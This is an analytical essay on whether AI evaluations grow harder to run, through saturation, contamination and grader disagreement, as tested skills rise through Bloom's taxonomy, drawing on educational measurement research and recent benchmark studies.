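# Whether AI evaluations get harder to run as the skill tested rises from recall to creation

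## Bloom's levels, and what makes an evaluation difficult

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which developers run on each new model to compare it with earlier ones. Companies, governments and safety researchers rely on the scores, but the scores can mislead. The best models may all score so close to the maximum that the test no longer ranks them. The questions may have leaked into a model's training data. The people who mark the answers may disagree about which are good.

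These troubles may grow as the skill being tested becomes more advanced. A quiz on capital cities looks easy to run, while a test of whether a model can design a new experiment looks hard. Checking whether this pattern holds requires a scale of skills. Bloom's taxonomy, a well-known scale from education, orders six kinds of thinking from recalling a fact to making something new.

### The six levels

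Bloom's taxonomy began as a way to save examiners work. Krathwohl (2002), in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, recounts that Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, wanted universities to share banks of test questions, sorted by the educational goal each question measured. Bloom gathered a group of measurement specialists, including Krathwohl. Their handbook, *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues, 1956), set out six classes: Knowledge, Comprehension, Application, Analysis, Synthesis and Evaluation.

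The order is based on the idea that a simple behaviour A joins with another to make a more complex behaviour AB, which then becomes part of ABC. If so, students should solve problems that need only A more often than problems that need AB. Bloom and colleagues saw "an unmistakable trend" in this direction in their own examinations, though they called the evidence not entirely satisfactory, and later examination data have not always supported the prediction. The prediction is about how often students get a question wrong, not how hard the answers are to mark.

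In 2001 a team led by Lorin Anderson and Krathwohl revised the scheme. They changed the names to verbs and swapped the top two levels, so Create (formerly Synthesis) is now above Evaluate. The table lists the revised levels with a question about bread for each.

| Level (1956 name) | Kind of thinking | A question about bread |
|---|---|---|
| Remember (Knowledge) | Retrieving something from long-term memory | Which ingredient makes a bread dough rise? |
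| Understand (Comprehension) | Working out the meaning of a message | Explain in your own words why dough rises more slowly in a cold kitchen. |
| Apply (Application) | Carrying out a procedure in a given situation | A recipe uses 350 g of water for 500 g of flour. How much water do 800 g of flour need? |
| Analyze (Analysis) | Breaking material into parts and seeing how they relate | Here is a baker's log for a loaf that came out dense. Which step went wrong? |
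| Evaluate (Evaluation) | Judging against criteria and standards | Which of these two recipes suits a beginner better, given cost, time and risk of failure? |
| Create (Synthesis) | Putting elements together into something new and coherent | Devise a bread that uses up leftover porridge, and write the recipe. |

Evaluate, with a capital letter, is the fifth level, a kind of thinking that a test may require, while an evaluation is the test itself.

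The swap of the top two levels suggests that their order shouldn't be relied on too heavily. Bloom and colleagues put judging last in 1956 because they thought it drew to some extent on all the other classes and added criteria, including values, but they accepted that the classes could be arranged differently. A pattern in AI evaluations that appears only when Create is placed above Evaluate would therefore be weak evidence. The lower levels can also overlap. The revisers no longer insist on a strict hierarchy, and Krathwohl notes that explaining something, which belongs to Understand, can take more complex thought than executing a routine procedure, which belongs to Apply. He still expects the categories to run from simple to complex when the middle of each is compared.

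The revision also gave knowledge its own scale. The old Knowledge class had combined a verb (recall) with a noun (the thing recalled), and the revision separated them. It divided the noun side into four kinds of knowledge. A baker has factual knowledge of the names of flours, conceptual knowledge of how temperature governs fermentation and procedural knowledge of how to knead. The fourth kind, metacognitive knowledge, is knowledge about thinking, including one's own, such as a baker's knowledge that she always judges dough ready too soon. Any verb can be paired with any kind of knowledge, and only the verb determines a task's cognitive level. Krathwohl describes a class in which pupils write a persuasive editorial on the British taxes that preceded the American Revolution, and he lists the task under Create twice, once with factual and once with conceptual knowledge.

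A question's level also depends on who is answering it. Bloom and colleagues describe two students who solve the same algebra problem. One recalls the solution from class, while the other has never seen the problem and has to reason from general principles. The students' written answers may look identical. Bloom and colleagues concluded that nobody can classify a test question without knowing, or assuming, what the test-takers have already learned. This is a serious obstacle to classifying questions for a language model, because developers seldom publish their training data in full. The question about the dense loaf is at Analyze for a model that has never seen that baker's log, but at Remember for one whose training data included a forum thread that solved it.

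### Hard to answer and hard to mark

Item difficulty is how often test takers get a question wrong. Evaluation difficulty is how hard it is to get a trustworthy measurement from their answers. "A hard test" can mean either, but a question can easily be hard in one sense and not the other. Hardly anyone knows the year in which some small market town first fixed the price of a loaf, yet a marker who has the date can check an answer in a second. Almost anyone can write a four-line poem about bread, but two experienced editors may rank the same ten poems quite differently.

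Item difficulty also varies within a single level. Recall and recognition both belong to Remember, but Paul Pintrich (2002), in *The Role of Metacognitive Knowledge in Learning, Teaching, and Assessing*, points out that recalling a fact is harder than recognising it among several options, because recall requires an active search of memory. Huber and Niklaus (2025), who applied the scheme to AI benchmarks in *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, list as one weakness that tasks in one benchmark can share a level and still differ a good deal in difficulty. So a model's score at any level, from Remember to Create, does not show how hard that level is to measure or whether the measurement was sound.

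Examiners knew that higher-level skills were hard to evaluate long before language models existed. In discussing Synthesis (later Create), Bloom and colleagues warn that a new poem, piece of music or design "may defy evaluation", and ask who should judge it and by what standard. They fall back on the opinion of competent judges, helped by checklists, which they distrust a little because a judge using one can reward the parts of a work and miss the whole. They also worry about sampling. A task that takes days or weeks leaves room for only one product per student, which may represent the student badly because creative performance may vary with mood and stimulation.

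The handbook makes an exception for Synthesis tasks that start from symbols or propositions and deduce what follows from them. Its objectives for this part of the class include making mathematical discoveries. The product of such a task has to meet "rigorous objective criteria", and subjective standards play almost no part. In 1956, the difficulty of marking already varied within a single level, depending on the kind of product.

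Huber and Niklaus run into a similar unevenness with AI. They find it difficult to name a metric with clear limits for Create. One candidate, the TuringAdvice benchmark, has models write advice for a person in a given situation and compares it with advice from humans. A model that won every comparison would have beaten those humans, but better advice might still be possible. They see less of a problem for Evaluate, because a fact-checking task can have a maximum score. If they are right, the difficulty does not rise smoothly even over the last two steps.

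### Saturation, contamination and disagreement

A test is saturated when it no longer separates the best models and their scores are near the highest level the test allows. Five models that all get 97 or 98 out of 100 on a bread quiz have saturated it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses "stagnation" for a test on which the top models are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, as when five models all score about 30. A better model may still pull ahead on such a test. The paper's definition of saturation doesn't require models to match human performance, since models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another. Saturation can be good news, because on a valid test it can mean that models have solved the task.

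Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. A model whose training text included a web page with the bread quiz and its answer key may score 98 without being able to answer a new question about dough. The algebra student who remembers last week's lesson is a human example of the same problem. Contamination raises the score and lowers the level of thinking that the score reflects.

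Grader disagreement is how much qualified graders differ in the marks they give the same answer. For example, one master baker might pass the porridge bread while another fails it.

Raw percentages flatter graders, because two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two bakers each mark the same 100 recipes as pass or fail, a kappa of 1 means they agree on every recipe, and a kappa of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

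| | Baker B passes | Baker B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker A passes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Baker A fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The bakers agree on 60 + 20 = 80 recipes, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each baker passes 70 per cent. If they marked independently at those rates, they would both pass a recipe with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

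Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the graders. Suppose the recipes were better, so that both bakers passed 75, both failed 5, and each passed 10 that the other failed. They would still agree on 80 out of 100, but each would now pass 85 per cent, so chance agreement would rise to 0.745 and kappa would fall to about 0.22. Kappas from two different tests, say one in medicine and one in law, can therefore differ even when the graders agree equally often.

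Huber and Niklaus used kappa to measure how well people and language models agree on Bloom's levels. Two annotators with backgrounds in computer science but not teaching labelled 43 benchmark tasks and talked through their differences. Huber and Niklaus compared the agreed labels with those from four language models using a weighted kappa, which treats a confusion between neighbouring levels as a smaller error than one between Remember and Create. Agreement between the human and model labels averaged about 0.63 for the cognitive level and only about 0.3 for the kind of knowledge. Some tasks fell between two levels. For example, working out whether a logical expression is true or false seemed to involve both Understand and Apply.

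Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, found much higher agreement, with kappas of 0.89 to 0.92 among two people and a language model. They labelled 1,633 single steps in AI models' written reasoning, which is a narrower job than labelling a whole task. One of the two people was an author, and the authors had trained the other. Bloom's levels seem reliable enough to tell a test of recall from a test of invention, but a difference of one level between two benchmarks probably deserves little trust.

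### The claim and its rivals

The strong form of the claim is that all three problems get worse at every level. With each step from Remember towards Create, evaluations would saturate faster, leaked material would distort results more, and graders would disagree more.

The part about saturation looks problematic. If higher-level tasks are also harder for models, scores on them start lower and have further to rise before they bunch at the top, so those tests would probably saturate later. Where a Create task has no highest possible score, as with the advice benchmark, it is unclear what being near the ceiling would mean. Such a test might never count as saturated even if it measures skill poorly.

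In the weak form of the claim, only some of the problems increase with the level of the task, or they increase only because higher-level tasks tend to lack an answer key. The second possibility can be tested with a Create task that has a mechanical check, such as writing a new computer program that has to pass a suite of tests. If the strong claim is right, the result should still be hard to measure, because the thinking is still creative. If the missing answer key is the only cause, the difficulty should mostly disappear, and it should also appear at the bottom of the scale, in factual questions on which reference books conflict.

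This makes checkability, meaning whether a mechanical procedure can confirm a correct answer, the most important alternative to cognitive level as an explanation. Age is another, because older tests have had longer to leak and developers have had longer to work on them. A quiz of simple facts may well be older than a test of research skill. Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks and found that age and size predicted saturation strongly, while closed answer formats such as multiple choice made little difference. If we compare levels without accounting for age, we could mistake an effect of age for an effect of cognitive level.

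A test with fewer questions gives a less precise score. If a model gets half of 1,000 quiz questions right, the standard error of its score is about 1.6 percentage points. With 20 long projects and the same success rate, the standard error is about 11 points, and two models of quite different ability may get similar scores. Long creative tasks cost more to set and mark, so tests of Create will often be small. Bloom's examiners described this sampling problem, which would affect a 20-question recall test just as much.

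Missing context can also make answers harder to grade, which can be mistaken for an effect of a high Bloom level. Suppose someone writes, "My loaf came out dense, what should I change?" without mentioning the flour, the oven or how long the dough stood. One baker marks a reply as excellent because it blames the yeast, while another marks it down because the oven seems the likelier cause. Each has assumed different details without saying so, and they might agree at once if they could see the recipe.

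## Exams for people: are higher-level questions harder to pass and to mark?

Students took exams sorted by Bloom's levels for decades before anyone applied the levels to a language model. If the kind of thinking a question requires makes it harder to pass or to mark, those exams should show it.

### Do the levels build on one another?

Bloom and colleagues supposed that each level builds on the one before. If so, a student has to master one level before working at the next, though mastering it does not guarantee success there. For example, someone who cannot explain why dough rises should also fail to work out why a particular loaf came out dense.

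*A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Madaus, Woods and Nuttall, 1973) tested whether the taxonomy's levels form a chain, in which each level depends directly only on the one below it. It used multiple regression, which estimates how well one score predicts another while holding other scores constant. If the levels form a chain, a student's Comprehension score should help predict the Application score, and the Knowledge score should add nothing further, because knowledge could help with application only through comprehension. A parallel analysis included g, the general ability that psychologists infer from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The links between neighbouring levels and the links between levels further apart both depended very heavily on g.

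This weakens the case that each skill depends on the one below it. Able students tend to do well on most things, so scores at two levels can rise together even if neither skill depends on the other. But it doesn't refute the idea, because tests of general ability also require analysis and inference, so controlling for general ability may remove some of what the taxonomy describes.

Another statistical test, in *A General Approach for Testing for Correlated Errors in Longitudinal Data*, gave Bloom's order more support. It used a reasoning test taken by pupils in grades six to eight, and the levels mostly followed the expected order, with analysis before synthesis and evaluation. But all the pupils were in a programme for the gifted, and the finding covers only the upper half of the scale.

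In *Rethinking Bloom's Taxonomy*, a progress report on the taxonomy's revision, Anderson (1999) gives one reason the revisers stopped insisting on a strict hierarchy. People often learn in ways specific to a subject, so the levels might form a hierarchy in one discipline but not in another. Anderson also argues that virtually all problems require several kinds of thinking at once. A solver may have to analyse what type of problem it is, remember the relevant facts and judge whether the answer is reasonable. If so, a student can fail a Create task because they don't know a fact, and the mark will not show that this was the reason.

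### Complexity is not difficulty

Testers distinguish an item's difficulty from its complexity, the kind of thinking it requires. In *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, Rush, Rankin and White (2016) illustrate the simplest kind of question with one from veterinary medicine that asks which of several species has no gall bladder. A student either knows the answer or doesn't, but the question could still be harder than a routine case that requires some reasoning. Difficulty also depends on how the examiner writes the wrong options. In the 2016 study, students correctly answered about 95 per cent of questions with an implausible wrong option and about 80 per cent of the rest.

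Several studies of professional examinations have examined whether more complex questions are also more difficult in practice. Rush and colleagues classified every usable question that one class of 112 third-year veterinary students faced in a year. *Relationships between Bloom’s taxonomy, judges’ estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties* (Hamamoto, Silva and colleagues, 2020) analysed a multiple-choice test that 771 final-year students took at Brazilian medical schools. In *Are faculty predictions or item taxonomies useful for estimating the outcome*, Kibble and Johnson (2011) had eight teachers label their own questions for an undergraduate physiology course.

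| Study | Questions | Levels covered | Wrong answers as the level rises | Separation of strong from weak students as the level rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush and colleagues | 1,925 | Almost all in the lowest four | More | Better |
| Hamamoto and colleagues | 119 | Three bands, low to high | 29, 34 and 36 per cent; not significant (correlation 0.17, P = 0.06) | Better |
| Kibble and Johnson | About 300 | Knowledge, Comprehension, Application | No significant change (correlation of level with scores −0.09, P = 0.14) | No significant change |

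The three results conflict less than their significance tests suggest. In all of them the higher-level questions were, if anything, harder. The effect is small in the two studies that report a correlation. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the questions' difficulty ranks. A study of 119 questions could easily miss an effect of that size, whereas with 1,925 questions a simple correlation of only 0.05 would count as significant. A fourth study, *Knowledge, application and how about competence*, found no association among 100 dental questions, but 79 of them were at one level and only one was at the highest, so it had little chance of detecting one.

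Errors in the labels may hide part of the effect. Rush and colleagues warn that curriculum experts may place a question lower than subject specialists would, and random mislabelling of this sort pulls a correlation towards zero. Differences between subjects can also distort the comparison. In the Brazilian test, 85 per cent of the public health questions were in the lowest band, and public health was also the easiest field, with 29 per cent of answers wrong. A difference between levels could therefore partly reflect differences between subjects, such as public health and surgery.

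Teachers seem to notice sources of difficulty that Bloom levels leave out. When Hamamoto and colleagues asked a panel to predict difficulty directly, students missed 28 per cent of the questions the panel expected to be easy, 37 per cent of the medium ones and 49 per cent of the difficult ones. Error rates varied much more across these categories than across the Bloom bands, even though the panel categorised only 54 per cent of the questions correctly. The teachers in Kibble and Johnson were right 48 per cent of the time, and their predictions also tracked the scores better than the levels did.

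The levels don't account for how familiar the topic is. Kumar, Suneja and Swee (2021), in *Development and Test-Item Analysis of a Freely Available 1900-Item Question Bank*, gave rheumatology questions to 32 people, most of them specialist trainees. The average score was 81 per cent on disorders of the peripheral nerves and 33 per cent on Whipple disease, a rare infection. Scores were mostly lower in the later sections of the bank, so tiredness may account for some of that gap.

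The last column of the table is relevant to saturation because a question that strong and weak students get right equally often does not help rank them. Testers use a discrimination index to measure how well a question separates the two groups. Rush and colleagues calculated it as the share of correct answers among the top 27 per cent of students minus the share among the bottom 27 per cent, and they give 0.20 as a reasonable target.

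An easy question cannot reach that target. Suppose 95 of 100 students answer correctly. Even if all five who fail are among the bottom 27, the index is at most 5/27, or about 0.19. If 80 answer correctly, it can reach 20/27, or 0.74. The veterinary students got 83 per cent right on average, so their higher-level questions may have separated them better because they were harder. That explanation works less well for the Brazilian test, where about a third of the answers were wrong and even the questions in the lowest band were hard enough to separate students. The index still rose from 0.28 in the lowest band to 0.35 in the highest.

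In two of the three studies, higher-level questions measured ability better than recall questions did, contrary to the strong claim. But these questions had fixed answers, and such exams hardly test the skills at the top of the scale. Only two of the 1,925 veterinary questions required students to evaluate how someone had managed a case. Hamamoto and colleagues did put 52 questions in a band for synthesis and evaluation, but a student can pick the best of four treatment plans without devising one, and the researchers acknowledge a debate over whether multiple choice can test the creation of anything new.

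### When markers have no answer key

A machine can mark a multiple-choice paper, whatever thinking went into the answers. Measuring how much markers disagree therefore requires work that students produce themselves, and the classic example is the essay.

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-grade scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94 per cent received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31, where 1 would mean that they ranked the papers in the same order and 0 that their grades were unrelated.

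The spread of grades is better known than the correlation but less informative, because it depends on the size of the panel. With 53 readers, a few eccentric marks are enough to fill the scale, while a panel of five could not have produced seven different grades for the same piece of work. The correlation does not rise or fall with panel size in this way, and at 0.31 it is low. More than half of the variation in the grades came from random error or individual readers' tastes.

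Diederich and colleagues also found a substantial core of agreement on the general merit of the papers, along with five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good. An earlier study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), compared 20 readers of 38 essays and found considerable agreement, plus three weak groupings that might have been due to chance.

Where readers share a core of agreement, an examiner can recover it by averaging. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of an average mark, meaning how closely it should correlate with the average from another panel of the same size:

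reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of readers and r is the typical correlation between two of them. With r at 0.31, five readers give a reliability of about 0.69, and it takes about 20 to reach 0.90. Averaging can therefore largely offset disagreement on this scale, but it takes many readers. It does not settle which school of thought is right, because a panel of lawyers and a panel of novelists might each be very reliable and still prefer different essays.

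The other remedy is to tell the markers what to look for. The 1961 readers had no such guidance because Diederich and colleagues wanted to see the differences of opinion that appear in "uncontrolled grading". Their figures show how much educated people differ when they mark without guidance, and trained examiners with a common guide might do considerably better. In 1966 Diederich produced an analytical scale for student essays, which Haswell discusses alongside the earlier study in *Paul B. Diederich?*. *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, a report from the early 1950s, had concluded that attempts to improve essay tests had run into "a stone wall".

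Reviewers can agree closely when the criteria are narrow. Writing a good exam question is a small act of creation. In a modern example, Kumar and colleagues checked each of their 1,900 questions against ten written criteria. Agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.94 in the first round and 0.98 in the second, after they had rewritten the weakest questions. Agreement was perfect on whether a question kept within a length limit and whether its options were in a logical order, and 0.95 on whether the question suited an advanced trainee. The reviewers had drawn up the criteria themselves, and nobody reviewed the same questions without them, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from using the list. Agreement on length and order also doesn't mean that reviewers would agree on whether a question is worth asking.

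An examiner can make markers agree more closely by turning a test of Evaluate or Create into a test of Remember, perhaps without noticing. Anderson expected the taxonomy's structure to show more clearly in the scoring rubric, the list of criteria for marking an answer, than in the task itself. For example, an essay might ask whether a town should have fixed the price of bread. If the rubric gives a point for each relevant fact, markers will probably agree closely, and a student with a good memory can earn full marks. If it rewards the quality of the judgement, markers will have more to disagree about.

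None of this evidence isolates the effect of cognitive level on marking. Diederich and colleagues did not compare essays that called for invention with essays that called for recall. The contrast between their readers and a marking machine is mainly between work without an answer key and work with one, so how easily the answers can be checked could explain it as well as cognitive level could.

### From students to AI systems

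If AI systems resembled students, Bloom's level would only weakly predict which questions they get wrong, and a well-made higher-level question with a fixed answer would separate strong systems from weak ones at least as well as a recall question. Models that did well at one level would also tend to do well at the others, as able students do, so it would be hard to tell what a score at any single level measured.

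The resemblance may not hold, because the levels describe how people learn. The thinking a question requires depends on what the test taker has already learned, as with Bloom's two algebra students, and a language model learns differently from any student. It has been trained on far more text than a person could read, in an order no teacher planned. A model may easily recall a rare disease that most trainees fail to identify, but a task that every trainee has practised on patients may not be routine for it.

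The findings about marking should carry over better, since they concern the people who read the answers. Fifty-three readers with no common standard would presumably disagree about a model's essays too, and might appear to disagree more. The students of 1961 varied widely in ability, and two readers can more easily agree on a ranking when the papers differ widely in quality. If several models all write competent essays, the correlation between readers could fall below 0.31 even if each reader is as careful and consistent as before.

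## Benchmarks sorted by level: where models lose marks

Researchers have sorted AI benchmarks by Bloom's levels, much as examiners sorted questions for students. The scores at each level are evidence about how hard the questions are, while the sorting is evidence about how hard the evaluations are to run, because comparing levels requires usable tests at every level and labels that people agree on.

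### Almost nothing at the top

Huber and Niklaus took their 43 tasks from the benchmarks that developers cite when they release a model. They placed one task at Remember, 11 at Understand, 15 at Apply and 16 at Analyze, and none at Evaluate or Create. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 0.99 on Remember, 0.89 on Understand, 0.93 on Apply and 0.76 on Analyze, where 1 means every answer was right.

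These scores are too old to show what current models can do, and they were weak evidence about the levels even when they were new. The 0.99 comes from a single task, which lists items such as a fish, a bear and a frog and asks how many there are, so it tests counting rather than recall. A small Claude 3 model scored only 0.46 on it, in one case giving a wrong answer because it counted fruits that were not on the list. The fall from Apply to Analyze is better supported, since it rests on 31 tasks and appears in the scores of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. But tasks at the two levels can also differ in subject, length and format, and any of these could have caused the fall.

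In *From Remembering to Metacognition*, Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025) surveyed 23 benchmarks in mathematics, code, professional examinations, general knowledge and common sense. They had a language model label individual questions and found most of them at Remember and Understand, lower levels than Huber and Niklaus had found for most tasks. The two teams disagree even about material they share. Huber and Niklaus put GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, at Apply, while Zhang and colleagues list mathematics among the fields where the lowest two levels dominate. They also list code there, although their survey includes MBPP and CodeElo, in which models write programs. These two benchmarks would rank much higher if writing a new program counted as creation.

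For a third mapping, *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 1,080 questions from MMMU, a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text. The model placed about 66 per cent of them at Analyze and less than 1.1 per cent at Evaluate and Create combined.

The mappings differ on where most questions lie, but all show very few at Create. One likely reason is that benchmark builders prefer answers that a program can score. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) say they chose multiple choice for *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* to avoid the subjectivity and inconsistency of grading open answers. If other builders reason the same way, the shortage of Create questions is some evidence that creative work is harder to measure, but the evidence is indirect because open-ended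 tasks also cost more to write and run.

### One scenario, four questions

A fairer comparison keeps the subject matter fixed and varies only the level. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* with BloomQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on teaching, diet and caregiving. They had a language model write short scenarios in which someone fails to follow a piece of published advice, such as one of the US dietary guidelines. The scenario never names the advice. Each scenario has four questions about that advice, and their wording and answer options depend on the level. The table uses one of their examples, retrieval practice, which means having students recall material from memory.

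| Level | Question | What happens to the options | The retrieval option, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Which practice is violated in this scenario? | They stay as plain descriptions | Use retrieval practice to build lasting memory |
| Understand | Which practice best explains why this challenge occurred? | They become causes and effects | Students forgot the main ideas for lack of retrieval practice |
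| Apply | Which practice should be used next time to address the problem? | They become plans | Open the next class with a short retrieval quiz |
| Analyze | Which practice best fits this scenario compared to the others? | They gain pros and cons | Retrieval practice helps retention but may add to the grading |

Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered 2,400 questions in each subject. Averaged over the eight, the percentages of correct answers were:

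| Subject | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 62 | 56 | 49 | 74 |
| Diet | 67 | 56 | 62 | 58 |
| Caregiving | 67 | 73 | 72 | 81 |

No single order of difficulty fits all three subjects. In teaching and caregiving, Analyze was the easiest level. In diet, Remember and Apply were both easier than Analyze, and Understand did not differ reliably from it.

The design may explain part of this. A list of pros and cons gives the reader more clues. If the scenario describes students who keep forgetting things, an option that mentions better retention is easy to match to it. Such clues may help less with dietary advice, because many habits promise the same benefit, such as a healthier heart. The Remember question is also not really a test of recall, because the model has to work out which practice an unfamiliar scenario falls under, and the revised taxonomy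 puts that sort of classification under Understand. BloomQA shows that rewording the options can shift scores by 25 points in teaching, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the kind of thinking required changes.

In the professional examinations, higher-level questions tended to separate strong students from weak ones better. Among the models, the gap between the best and worst was widest at Analyze in all three subjects. In teaching, it was 69 points at Analyze and 55 at Remember. The caregiving result depends on one weak model, Mixtral 8×7B, but the pattern holds in teaching and diet without it. A question can evidently be easy for most models and still separate strong models from weak ones.

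### The order keeps changing

Other studies drop the fixed scenario and gather far more questions. *STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 20,374 problems from existing benchmarks in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4o labelled each problem with a Bloom level, and students with relevant degrees checked a tenth of the labels. Sixteen fairly small Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then answered the problems.

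Li and colleagues report that scores peak at Understand. Judging by the percentages, that peak rests on very few questions. Every chemistry score at Understand is a multiple of one thirteenth, which points to about 13 questions. In mathematics, all 16 models score 0 at Understand, probably because the category is almost empty. Create also seems to have few questions. Every mathematics score there is a multiple of 12.5 per cent, as it would be with eight questions, and every biology score is either 0 or 100, which suggests a single question.

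Scores at Apply and Analyze are more reliable because those levels contain most of the problems. From Apply to Analyze, all 16 models get worse in mathematics and better in the other three subjects. Qwen3-14B-Instruct, one of the strongest, falls from 64 to 39 per cent in mathematics but rises from 26 to 39 in physics and from 32 to 61 in biology. Li and colleagues attribute the fall in mathematics to a collapse in symbolic reasoning once a problem calls for more than following a formula. A simpler explanation is that the mathematics pool mixes school word problems with olympiad problems. If the labeller mostly put the school problems at Apply and the olympiad problems at Analyze, scores would fall regardless of what the levels measure.

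Medical scores fit the expected order better. In *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six families of models on grasping medical knowledge, applying it and solving problems set in clinical scenarios. Scores fell significantly from each level to the next, and model size mattered more at the higher levels. As in the STEM pool, though, each level used different tasks, so the fall may not come from the level alone.

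The clearest sign that the order is not fixed comes from a test on the culture of Taiwan's Hakka minority. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*, wrote 10,158 multiple-choice questions across all six levels. Three models took the test twice, once from memory and once with a tool that retrieved passages from a Hakka archive. Their average scores, in per cent, were:

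| | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze | Evaluate | Create |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 72 | 85 | 81 | 81 | 85 | 84 |
| With retrieval | 94 | 95 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 86 |

From memory, Remember was the hardest level. With retrieval it was nearly the easiest, and Create became the hardest. The questions had not changed.

Lee and colleagues found no significant effect of level (p = 0.065), meaning that if level made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 6.5 per cent of the time. They appear to have counted the table's "overall" row as a seventh level. With only the six real levels, p is about 0.08. Neither p-value shows that level makes no difference, because the test assumes that a level raises or lowers scores by the same amount in every condition. The low Remember scores from memory and the high ones with retrieval therefore partly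 cancel out.

Which of the top two levels is harder also varies between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues built a test covering all six levels and gave it to Qwen2.5-7B. It scored about 81 per cent on each of the lowest three levels, 76 at Analyze, 68 at Evaluate and 77 at Create. In the 1956 order, with Evaluation last, those scores seem to fall fairly smoothly. Evaluate was the easier of the two for Gemma 4 31B, a model from 2026, on BloomBench, the image-based benchmark that Abootorabi and colleagues built. It scored 93 per cent at Evaluate and 86 at Create on the English questions.

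Scores on BloomBench also depend heavily on the scoring method. The figures above are based on the letter each model gave as its answer. Abootorabi and colleagues also scored the models by which option's text they assigned the highest probability. Under that method, Gemma 4 31B's score at Create drops to 41 per cent, but its score at Remember drops further, to 27, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so its weakest level becomes Remember instead of Create. It is doubtful that these probabilities are the deeper test of a model's knowledge that Abootorabi and colleagues take them to be. The largest Gemma 3 model scores worst in its family under this method, and the researchers themselves suggest that training models to follow instructions may distort the probabilities.

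Few studies that sort questions by level include the strongest models of 2026. Islam and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, along with nine weaker models, on new questions drawn from textbooks. The best model in each subject missed 28 per cent of the questions in machine learning, 32 per cent in corporate finance and 50 per cent in personal finance. But they allowed only easy questions at the lower levels and, after finding that easy and medium questions hardly separated the models, kept only hard questions at the levels from Apply to Create. Comparing these hard questions with easy recall questions would therefore not show whether a difference in scores came from the level or the difficulty setting.

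### How far to trust the labels

All these comparisons assume that someone can tell which level a question belongs to. Huber and Niklaus compared their own labels with those of four language models and found weighted kappas of 0.51 to 0.69, with an average of about 0.63. The models mostly agreed more with one another than with Huber and Niklaus, with kappas of 0.59 to 0.78. Models with similar training may share misreadings, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

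Huber and Niklaus also trained a small classifier on 21,380 learning objectives that already had Bloom labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.92 on objectives it had not seen, where 1 means no missed or false labels. But its agreement with the people and the language models on the benchmark tasks never rose above 0.04, which is close to chance. Huber and Niklaus think this is because a learning objective describes a skill in the abstract, while a benchmark task is a particular problem. A teacher's objective often contains a verb that indicates its level, such as "list" or "compare", which is missing from a benchmark task like the puzzle about a fish, a bear and a frog.

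Zhang and colleagues report much higher consistency, above 90 per cent in every field, after checking their labels against three human experts and two other language models. But they counted a label as correct if it was no more than one level away. That rule is so generous that two labellers picking from the six levels at random would agree 44 per cent of the time. Of the 36 equally likely pairs of labels, 6 match exactly and 10 are one level apart, so 16 count as agreement.

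The within-one-level rule is even easier to satisfy on real benchmarks, because their questions cluster in a few levels. Of Huber and Niklaus's 43 tasks, 42 lie between Understand and Analyze. Someone who labelled every task "Apply" without reading any would be within one level on all 42 and score 98 per cent.

Some labels are also hard to defend. As an example of Analyze, Li and colleagues give a question about which of the four fundamental forces a pure gauge theory can never describe well. A physics student who has heard the answer in a lecture only has to remember it, as Bloom's algebra student remembered the solution from class. Checking more labels would reduce careless errors but not remove this problem.

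### Choosing a poem is not writing one

Chen and colleagues left Evaluate and Create out of BloomQA because they think multiple choice cannot validly test them. Abootorabi, Lee and Islam, each working with colleagues, all included multiple-choice questions at the Create level. In BloomBench, for instance, a model may have to pick which of four endings to a poem best fits the rhyme and the story. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "discriminative creativity" and consider it a prerequisite for creating.

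They have a point, since a writer who cannot tell a good ending from a bad one will probably not produce good ones reliably. But many people who can pick the best of four poems could not write any of them. Whoever wrote the four endings has already done the creative part, which is to find a good ending among countless possible ones. Choosing between the four is a judgement against criteria, which belongs to Evaluate.

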